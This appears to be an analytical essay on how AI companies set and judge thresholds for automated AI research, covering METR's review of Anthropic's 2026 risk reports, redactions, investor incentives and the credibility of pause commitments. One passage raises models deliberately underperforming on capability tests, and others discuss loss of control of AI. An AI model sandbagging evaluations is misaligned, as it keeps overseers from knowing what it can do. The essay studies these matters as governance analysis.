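Measured by speed, OpenAI's Critical threshold is far beyond Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, a year at double the ordinary pace brings an 81-fold scale-up. A year at five times the ordinary pace would bring about a 59,000-fold scale-up (9 to the fifth power). The companies use different baselines, so this is only a rough comparison, but a company could go well past Anthropic's threshold without coming near OpenAI's lagging indicator. The consequences differ too. OpenAI has promised to halt at Critical, while Anthropic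 lists measures it plans to take itself and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has crossed the lower line, High, but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, has not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for its tests for Critical abilities in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, the section headings mention tests for High and some "additional informational assessments", but no tests for Critical.

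OpenAI's High threshold is also hard to measure, and it gets harder as AI use spreads. OpenAI has to compare its researchers today with the same people in 2024, but a researcher who has organised a year's work around agents can't show what they add just by switching them off for a week.

OpenAI describes its business goals in much the same terms as its danger levels. It announced its automated research intern two months before it rated a publicly released model High. This is consistent, since the benchmark for High is a mid-career engineer, not an intern. The automated AI researcher it wants by 2028 is much closer to the leading indicator for Critical, which is a research scientist better than any human.

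### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has one threshold for speed and one for jobs. AI would reach the first by helping to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It would reach the second when it could do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

"Substantially" could mean much less than Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's fivefold pace, so Google DeepMind might reach its threshold for speed first. But because that threshold has no number, outsiders would struggle to show that the company had missed it. Google DeepMind's threshold for jobs is lower than Anthropic's in one respect, since it concerns a single team rather than the whole research staff.

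### Thresholds that register late

A company can measure an acceleration only after some of it has happened. The delay is especially long with OpenAI's lagging indicator, because the fivefold pace has to last for several months. Three months at that pace produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and six months produce two and a half years. If OpenAI relied on this indicator alone, it would not learn that it had to halt until it had already built the models the halt was supposed to delay.

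OpenAI can reply that it doesn't rely on this indicator alone. It would also have to halt if it found a superhuman research agent, regardless of how fast progress had been, and the High level is meant to warn it well before then. This is a reasonable answer if OpenAI can recognise such an agent in time, but "superhuman" is a high bar and the framework doesn't specify a test for it. A model might also do worse on tests than in real work, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI says it is still studying this problem and will assume the highest plausible result if it can't get a true one, but that helps only if someone suspects the test result is too low.

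Anthropic has dealt with the delay more directly, by allowing itself to act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. It had reason to. Zinner quotes its warning to investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and its admission that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

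Outside reviewers can check a record of past scores, but they can't fully check a company's forecast, because it depends on unreleased models and private plans. Forecasts can also be too high or too low, and a company that would rather not cross the line can forecast slower progress. Even so, relying on forecasts seems better than reaching a well-documented judgement a year late.

Thresholds based on jobs can be late for another reason. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. AI that does 90% of the work could speed up research a great deal without being able to replace anyone completely. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic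 had used. Anthropic's test of whether progress has doubled partly meets the objection about partial automation, but it brings back the problem of delay.

### Who decides

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge for themselves whether they have crossed their lines. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee supervises the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They also propose changes to the policy, including to where the line sits, and the board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

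Once Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it must obtain a public review from at least one external expert with no financial interest in the company if it has cut so much from the published risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Raising the threshold therefore postpones this obligation. METR has already reviewed parts of two Anthropic reports before that point, and the trust can now demand a review at any time. But these earlier reviews are at the discretion of Anthropic or the trust, and Anthropic decides when the obligation starts.

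These arrangements matter more because the thresholds mark a capability the companies want. Faster research is good news for investors, so a company could be biased towards announcing a threshold early as easily as towards denying it had been reached, depending on whether it cares more at the time about its share price or the duties that follow.

Lower and simpler thresholds would leave less room for either bias. Anthropic has suggested that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. It had such a checkpoint in 2025. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it was below both thresholds for AI research. An outsider could have run that test. But the test could rule out danger only while models failed it, and by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing about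 a third of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that people gave them. A new checkpoint would need tasks lasting weeks, so testers would need longer to set them and mark the results.

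## What happened when Anthropic neared its own line?

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic went from calling the risk from automated research "very low" to announcing that it had met its own threshold. Over the same months, it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR twice examined Anthropic's evidence on automated research, providing an outside check on how the company measured a capability it wants but considers dangerous.

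### February: a risk called "very low"

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering both the models it sells and those it uses only internally. In the February report, Anthropic argued that its models weren't good enough to set off a dramatic acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was still far from being able to take over all the company's AI research.

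Anthropic's tests could no longer show very well whether a model matched an entry-level researcher. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On most tasks in another suite, it scored at or near the maximum.

That left a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether, with three months of work on better tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of them thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and lacked "taste". They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

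Anthropic also tracked the pace of progress directly, by asking how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. In February it estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR later found that progress had roughly doubled in the year from October 2025, so the speed-up had probably begun by the time Anthropic called the pace steady.

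In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but said Anthropic hadn't shown it. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research. Such evidence is available only after a model has been in use for months, so it can't help a company decide whether to start using the next one.

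### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In that month's public Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which left it short of the doubling in its threshold.

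The company was also less confident in its assessment than it had been in February. Its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, which the report calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2, but it wasn't slowing development in general.

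METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

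At 1.97 times the ordinary pace, a year's work yields only 11 days less progress than two ordinary years. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from a doubling. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but readers couldn't have known that the company was almost at the line and might already have crossed it.

Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, because an admission of uncertainty doesn't reveal a research method. Anthropic also could have redacted the private wording when it apparently became public through METR in November, but didn't.

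### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Earlier outside reviews had been much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it didn't use that right and redacted nothing.

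For automated research, Anthropic shared far more of its data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying test results for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models themselves.

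METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Anthropic had written roughly the same thing in private and left it out in public.

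The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about the pace of progress itself. The main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

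The estimate of a doubling is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall interval as about 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Some benchmark evidence points to a smaller change. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The doubling appears once the unreleased models are included.

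This has at least two possible explanations. The rest of the industry may have sped up less than Anthropic, in which case part of the doubling may be specific to Anthropic. Or other companies may also be holding back their best models, so comparisons using their public models understate the general trend. Outsiders can't tell which is right without data that only the companies have.

METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its late September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a later report for a Haiku model.

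### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under the terms of the assessment, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

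The redactions cover some of the most important steps in the argument, including METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the speed-up and its analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can see rough evidence that progress has become faster, but they have to trust METR on why it did and how long the speed-up might last, and Anthropic's threshold depends on both.

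The missing evidence may not be conclusive either. METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it all.

### Had Anthropic already crossed?

The next day, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had. She compared METR's findings with two conditions in Anthropic's policy, that progress has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause, and judged that Anthropic met both. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

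Allowing for limited chips and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that AI must be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close to her figure. The agreement doesn't prove much, given METR's criticism in May of what such surveys can show.

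The strict wording of the threshold leaves room for doubt. Progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and causes other than AI seem to have raised that rate. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate. Progress would then have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to cross the line, and AI would so far have multiplied the pace by only about 1.7.

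This calculation is much more precise than the data behind it. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 includes values clearly below the threshold and values clearly above it. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, if further acceleration seems likely, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So it is debatable whether AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace, but by early November there was a strong case that Anthropic should expect it to.

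### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had made its 338-page prospectus public on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that 90 of those pages cover risk, including a warning that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, six of the nine safety risks concern AI itself, including recursive self-improvement, weapons development and cyberattack.

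Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", a form of recursive self-improvement in which Claude would build better versions of Claude. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. People who bought the shares were therefore paying for a capability that the filing also listed as a danger.

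On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to add its third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had returned to an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it lost $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. The amendment also added text on AI safety. Cotra quotes Anthropic as telling investors that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

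On its face, this statement is a warning. It is also encouraging for an investor who has just read about slower growth and an enormous bill for chips, because faster research is one of the main ways those chips could pay for themselves. Anthropic had a legal motive to include it as well, since American investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important.

"May imminently meet" is an odd phrase for this threshold because an expected doubling counts. A company that is confident it will soon double its pace has already met the threshold. The phrase makes sense only if Anthropic hadn't yet settled what it expected. Before the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

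### Reasons to shade the number

Investors would see a high figure as a sign that Anthropic is ahead, and regulators would see it as a sign that the company may be dangerous. The details behind the figure could show rivals how to catch up. Anthropic therefore has reasons to exaggerate the speed-up, to play it down and to keep the details secret.

Anthropic redacted a lot, and METR, which saw the removed material, reported that it mattered. The stated reason, protecting methods from competitors, is believable, because data on how a leading company trains its models would be valuable to its rivals. But the same redactions could also hide a weak argument or an alarming trend, and outsiders can't check what they cover. METR's table of missing evidence offers some protection, because it makes it hard to redact an entire line of argument unnoticed.

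Anthropic also played the figure down at least once. In August it gave the public a more definite answer than it had given in private, and the change favored the conclusion that it was below its threshold. It had raised that threshold in July, a week before the cut-off date for the same report. The record doesn't show the motive for either decision. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid regulators' attention or new duties, or an editor may have wanted a clear sentence and a policy team may have found a flaw in the old definition.

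There is no comparable example of exaggeration. Anthropic's public estimates were lower than what METR later found, and it had cautioned readers about its own most impressive figure, the eightfold increase in code. The change from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" in November isn't suspicious in itself, because the models had improved in between. Anthropic may still have invited METR in because it expected a flattering result. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made the invitation while preparing for its stock market debut.

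People usually trust an admission that goes against the speaker's interests. A drug company's report of a serious side effect is believable partly because it will hurt sales. The same reasoning would apply if Anthropic announced that its models could help make biological weapons. It is much weaker for automated research, because investors would also take an announcement that the danger has arrived as a sign that the product works. Anthropic's candour in November is welcome, but it isn't strong evidence that the company would be equally candid when candour is against its interests. The August statement is a better test of that, and Anthropic did less well on it.

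METR has interests too. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also depends on those companies for future access, which could make it lenient. There is little sign of leniency here, since METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned Anthropic's August statement in November.

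A fairly simple remedy for part of the conflict is to let regulators read the evidence without rivals seeing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. This wouldn't remove the temptation to tell investors and regulators different things, but it would make the difference much easier to catch.

### What crossing the line requires

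Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do surprisingly little. The safeguards for automated research at this level are industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic won't commit to following alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that an earlier version of the policy included a commitment to pause development.

The firmest new duty is the outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. METR had in effect already done this for the August report, so Anthropic must now continue something it began voluntarily. The duty is still worth having because Anthropic can no longer decline to invite a reviewer if the next report is embarrassing.

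In an essay on 12 September, while METR's team was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whatever other developers do, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's policy did not require it to slow its research before it sold its shares to the public on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its findings.

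## Should benefits count when a danger threshold is set?

Anthropic's policy let it keep developing its models after it met its own threshold for automated research. Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised safeguards that would reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Now it has to explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its work justify the risks.

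Three rules are common for deciding how much danger to accept. An absolute limit caps the risk regardless of the benefit. Under a marginal-risk rule, a developer counts only the risk its model adds to what already exists. A net-benefit rule allows any risk that the expected benefits outweigh. The same test results could lead a company to a different decision under each rule.

### Absolute limits

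The best argument for an absolute limit is that people can agree on it before they know what they stand to gain by breaking it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. There is also a moral argument that nobody may impose certain harms on others, whatever the benefit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the "red lines" that campaigners want for AI partly to arms control and humanitarian law.

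Britain applies such limits to nuclear safety. A plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between those figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement.

Benefits influence where regulators set these limits. When American nuclear regulators chose theirs, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should always consider benefits when they define a limit, and that the usual advice to ignore benefits holds only when someone applies the limit. An operator therefore can't use a regional electricity shortage to justify exceeding the limit, because the regulator has already taken the value of electricity into account.

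This is a sensible division, but it's hard to copy for AI. Nuclear and aviation engineers can estimate small probabilities from long records of how parts fail, and AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. The Dutch nuclear rule shows how demanding a strict limit can become. It limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 1,000 people to 1 in a billion. If regulators extended the formula to 10 million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 quadrillion, which no AI company could show it had met.

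Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level without new safeguards. Most companies have skipped the first step. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), their thresholds mostly reflect whether harm is possible, with little attention to how likely it is.

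Automated research also makes benefits hard to exclude. British nuclear operators may weigh the cost of a safeguard once the risk is below the upper limit, and that cost is mostly money. The main drawback of safeguards on automated research is that they slow it down, and speed is the main benefit of automating research. A developer that may weigh this drawback is therefore weighing the benefits too, even under a rule that supposedly excludes them.

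### Risk compared with what?

The argument for counting only marginal risk is that blocking a model that adds no danger protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, applies this reasoning to a model that only matches cheap tools already available. Withholding it would deprive honest users of the model and leave attackers about as well equipped as before. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the marginal approach generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk.

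The weakness is the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its new model with a world without modern AI, with its own last model, or with whatever its rivals have released. If it compares with the latest models, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from those already available. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison between successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope".

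A fixed baseline avoids the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, 2023-level technology, which keeps the accumulated risk visible, and the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently state which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise separates standards fixed at a particular date from assessments of what a new model adds.

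Comparing a developer's risk with its rivals' is especially misleading when the total risk is high. The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share should still be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter disputed this with the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would fall only to 96%, so each can describe its own contribution as about three percentage points. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it strengthens the case against comparison with rivals, because it shows that such a rule lets each developer be more dangerous when the others are more dangerous.

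The rule also makes little difference to the danger of losing control of AI. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a new risk rather than an increase in an existing one, so the marginal risk, measured against a world without advanced AI, is the whole risk.

### Net benefit, and a worked example

A net-benefit rule has the advantage of giving more weight to a cure for a disease than to a slightly better chatbot. Under the other rules, a developer might have to withhold both if they carried the same risk. Maritime regulators have used a version of this rule. They worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. They estimated the benefit from company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a basic scientific discovery may earn its developer very little.

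The rule is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated research project would bring society $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe it caused would cost $20 trillion. Suppose also that experts think the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 3%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 billion | Gain of $180 billion |
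| 1% | $200 billion | Break-even |
| 3% | $600 billion | Loss of $400 billion |

The decision changes at 1%, well inside the range that the experts consider plausible. Two honest people could agree on everything except this probability and reach opposite decisions, and a company that wanted to proceed would only have to argue for the lower part of the range. Someone who considered 0.1% and 3% equally likely should use the average, 1.55%, and reject the project. The high estimate accounts for most of that average, so showing that the risk is *probably* small isn't enough.

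Real estimates can be much less certain than this. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, estimated the risk that a well-resourced group would use AI to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance of the weapon's use at 5–20% per decade. When these ranges are multiplied, the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, and objects to treating the top of such a range as an upper limit on the true risk.

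The harm can also be too large to weigh against benefits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that with even a negligible chance of human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. No finite benefit could then justify any risk, and the rule would forbid nearly everything. To get a usable answer, someone has to put a finite value on human survival, and people who disagree about that value will disagree about whether the project is justified.

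An absolute limit doesn't remove the uncertainty about probability. In the example, the experts' range of 0.1% to 3% would fall on both sides of a 0.5% limit. But a regulator can decide in advance who has to prove what. If it required the developer to show that the risk is below 0.5%, the experts' estimate would not meet that requirement.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It describes an alternative from climate planning, Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many plausible futures instead of calculating one expected value. In the invented example, going ahead does well in some futures and terribly in others, while a delayed or smaller project might do tolerably in all of them. Nobody has tested the method much on advanced AI, but planners can use it without knowing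 how likely each future is.

### The rules companies follow now

Company policies combine firm limits with some weighing of benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company can't reduce. Below that level, Meta weighs risks against benefits. The nuclear system has a similar structure. But a model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, this means that Meta's model could stay below the limit if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

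OpenAI's policy is closer to an absolute limit on capability because it commits the company to halt at the Critical level. But it also requires that a danger be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, which is a marginal test with a fixed baseline.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards net benefit. It abandoned the earlier promise on the grounds that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its current policy also considers marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole imposes a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by its own small contribution, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what benefits continuing would bring. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant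 absolute risk even when its own share is small, which partly addresses the problem of a rising baseline.

So far, Anthropic has weighed the benefits only loosely. In its February Risk Report, it concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It listed benefits including discounts for nonprofits, tools for life scientists, safety methods that other companies could adopt, and advice to policymakers, but didn't estimate their total value. It wrote that the report's cost-benefit section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. A rough list is adequate when the risk is very low. Anthropic was less sure that the risk was very low by August, when it again concluded that its work passed the test.

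Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the claimed benefits but doubts that Anthropic can judge them objectively. In an earlier commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complained that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it judged reasonable itself. He described the change fairly. Anthropic's old rule could also have failed, because a company can interpret its own limit generously. But outsiders can at least argue about whether a company has broken a stated limit, and they have much less to check when it judges that benefits exceed risks.

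### When the developer gains first

In the worked example, the project either benefits society as a whole or doesn't. The calculation is different for a developer that receives much of the benefit early while the public bears most of the harm later.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer receives $80 billion of the $200 billion within two years. Any catastrophe would come ten years after the start, and the developer could lose at most $500 billion, its entire value. The public would bear the other $19.5 trillion in losses. The developer now breaks even at a 16% chance of catastrophe, while the public breaks even at about 0.6%. If the true chance were 3%, the developer would expect to gain $65 billion and the public would expect to lose $465 billion.

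Delay widens the gap because investors generally value distant losses less than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $500 billion loss in ten years counts as about $193 billion today, and the developer would break even at roughly 41%. Some of the people who approved the project could also have sold their shares by then.

These figures overstate the conflict in one respect. A developer's owners and staff would suffer in a global catastrophe too, which gives them personal reasons for caution that don't appear in the company's accounts. But they would bear only a tiny share of the harm and receive a large share of the early gains. This can affect even an honest developer's decision, by leading it to resolve its doubts in the direction that suits it.

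For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, since they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. A regulator could count both the benefits and the risks to patients and workers, without counting the developer's lead over its rivals as a public benefit.

### The cost of delay

Ignoring benefits can also lead to deaths. If automated research could produce a cure a year sooner, a year's delay means that some people the cure would have saved will die. Their deaths matter as much as deaths from an accident, though a regulator may face less blame for them because the victims are harder to identify.

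The usual reply is that delay often only postpones benefits, while some harms can't be undone. A cure that arrives in 2031 instead of 2030 still saves people every year from then on, but humanity might never recover from losing control of AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms. The same argument gives little support for delaying a model because of a fault its developer could correct next week.

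Even if this reply is right, delay does harm, because patients who die waiting never receive the benefits. But the harm to weigh against the risk is the loss of roughly one year of benefits for each year of delay, not the loss of the technology's whole value. Suppose a cure would save a million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill 200 million people (both invented figures). Counting only lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a reduction of about 1 in 8,000 would be enough, and people who also count future generations would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction.

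The disagreement is largely about whether a delay would lower the risk at all. Anthropic gave reasons on both sides in its February report. Slower progress would leave more time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to improve safeguards and to pass laws. But it might also let authoritarian states catch up with democracies, and if chips kept accumulating during the delay, progress could be even faster afterwards. Anthropic said it wasn't obvious which effects were larger. A delay with a definite purpose, such as finishing a safety test, is therefore much easier to defend than one that only postpones the same decision.

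Delay also harms a company differently from the public. Patients can benefit from a cure whichever company's model helps to find it, so one developer's pause may mean only a short wait for them, or none, while the developer may never regain its lead. Anthropic described its place among the leading companies as a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. It may be right, but a company that regards its own position as a public benefit will tend to see a temporary delay as a permanent loss.

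## Can a company credibly promise to stop at a capability it is trying to build?

A company that sees any delay as a permanent loss will find it hard to keep a promise to delay. Yet such promises have been central to how the leading AI companies regulate themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, argued for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank.

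In Karnofsky's main example, the developer's chosen "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious amateur so well that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model. He thought this would probably mean pausing development once there were warning signs.

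He expected such commitments to do more than help people who disagree about the danger reach agreement. Testers would have a definite question to answer, and companies would know which safeguards to pay for and by when. Governments could later make the rules that worked compulsory. He also saw that companies that kept their promises might fall behind careless rivals, so he suggested an escape clause. It would release a company if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models.

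The example is favourable because no AI company expects to make money from helping amateurs build weapons, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do expect to profit from automated research.

### Why a good promise can be worth breaking

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may abandon a policy that was right when it chose it, a problem called time inconsistency. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

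A company that has promised to stop will keep its promise only if

*P* > *C*

where *P* is the penalty it expects for breaking the promise and *C* is the cost of stopping. The penalty includes fines, lost customers, resignations and damaged trust. The cost is what the company loses by stopping, minus what it gains by avoiding an accident.

At a weapons threshold, *C* is mostly the cost of building filters and waiting until they work, after which the company can sell the model's other abilities. At a threshold for automated research, *C* is the value of the research, which is highest when research has just become much faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of research at the ordinary pace is worth $1 billion to a company, a faster month is worth proportionally more, and breaking the promise would cost $10 billion.

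| Pace of research when the promise falls due | Cost of a six-month stop | Penalty for breaking the promise | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $6 billion | $10 billion | Stop |
| Doubled, as in Anthropic's threshold | $12 billion | $10 billion | Continue |
| Five times faster, as in OpenAI's Critical level | $30 billion | $10 billion | Continue |

A penalty that would make it worthwhile to stop for nearly ten months at the ordinary pace of research would support a stop of less than two months at five times that pace. The penalty might also grow, because a frightening model would attract more attention, and the company's own fear of an accident would make stopping less of a net loss. But the promise would stay equally firm only if these effects kept up with the faster research.

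A company can also avoid stopping without openly breaking its promise. If it judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can conclude that the model hasn't. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of exposing a false denial, the expected penalty in the example would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. The company can also rewrite the promise before it has to stop, which may cost even less.

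### The promise Anthropic kept

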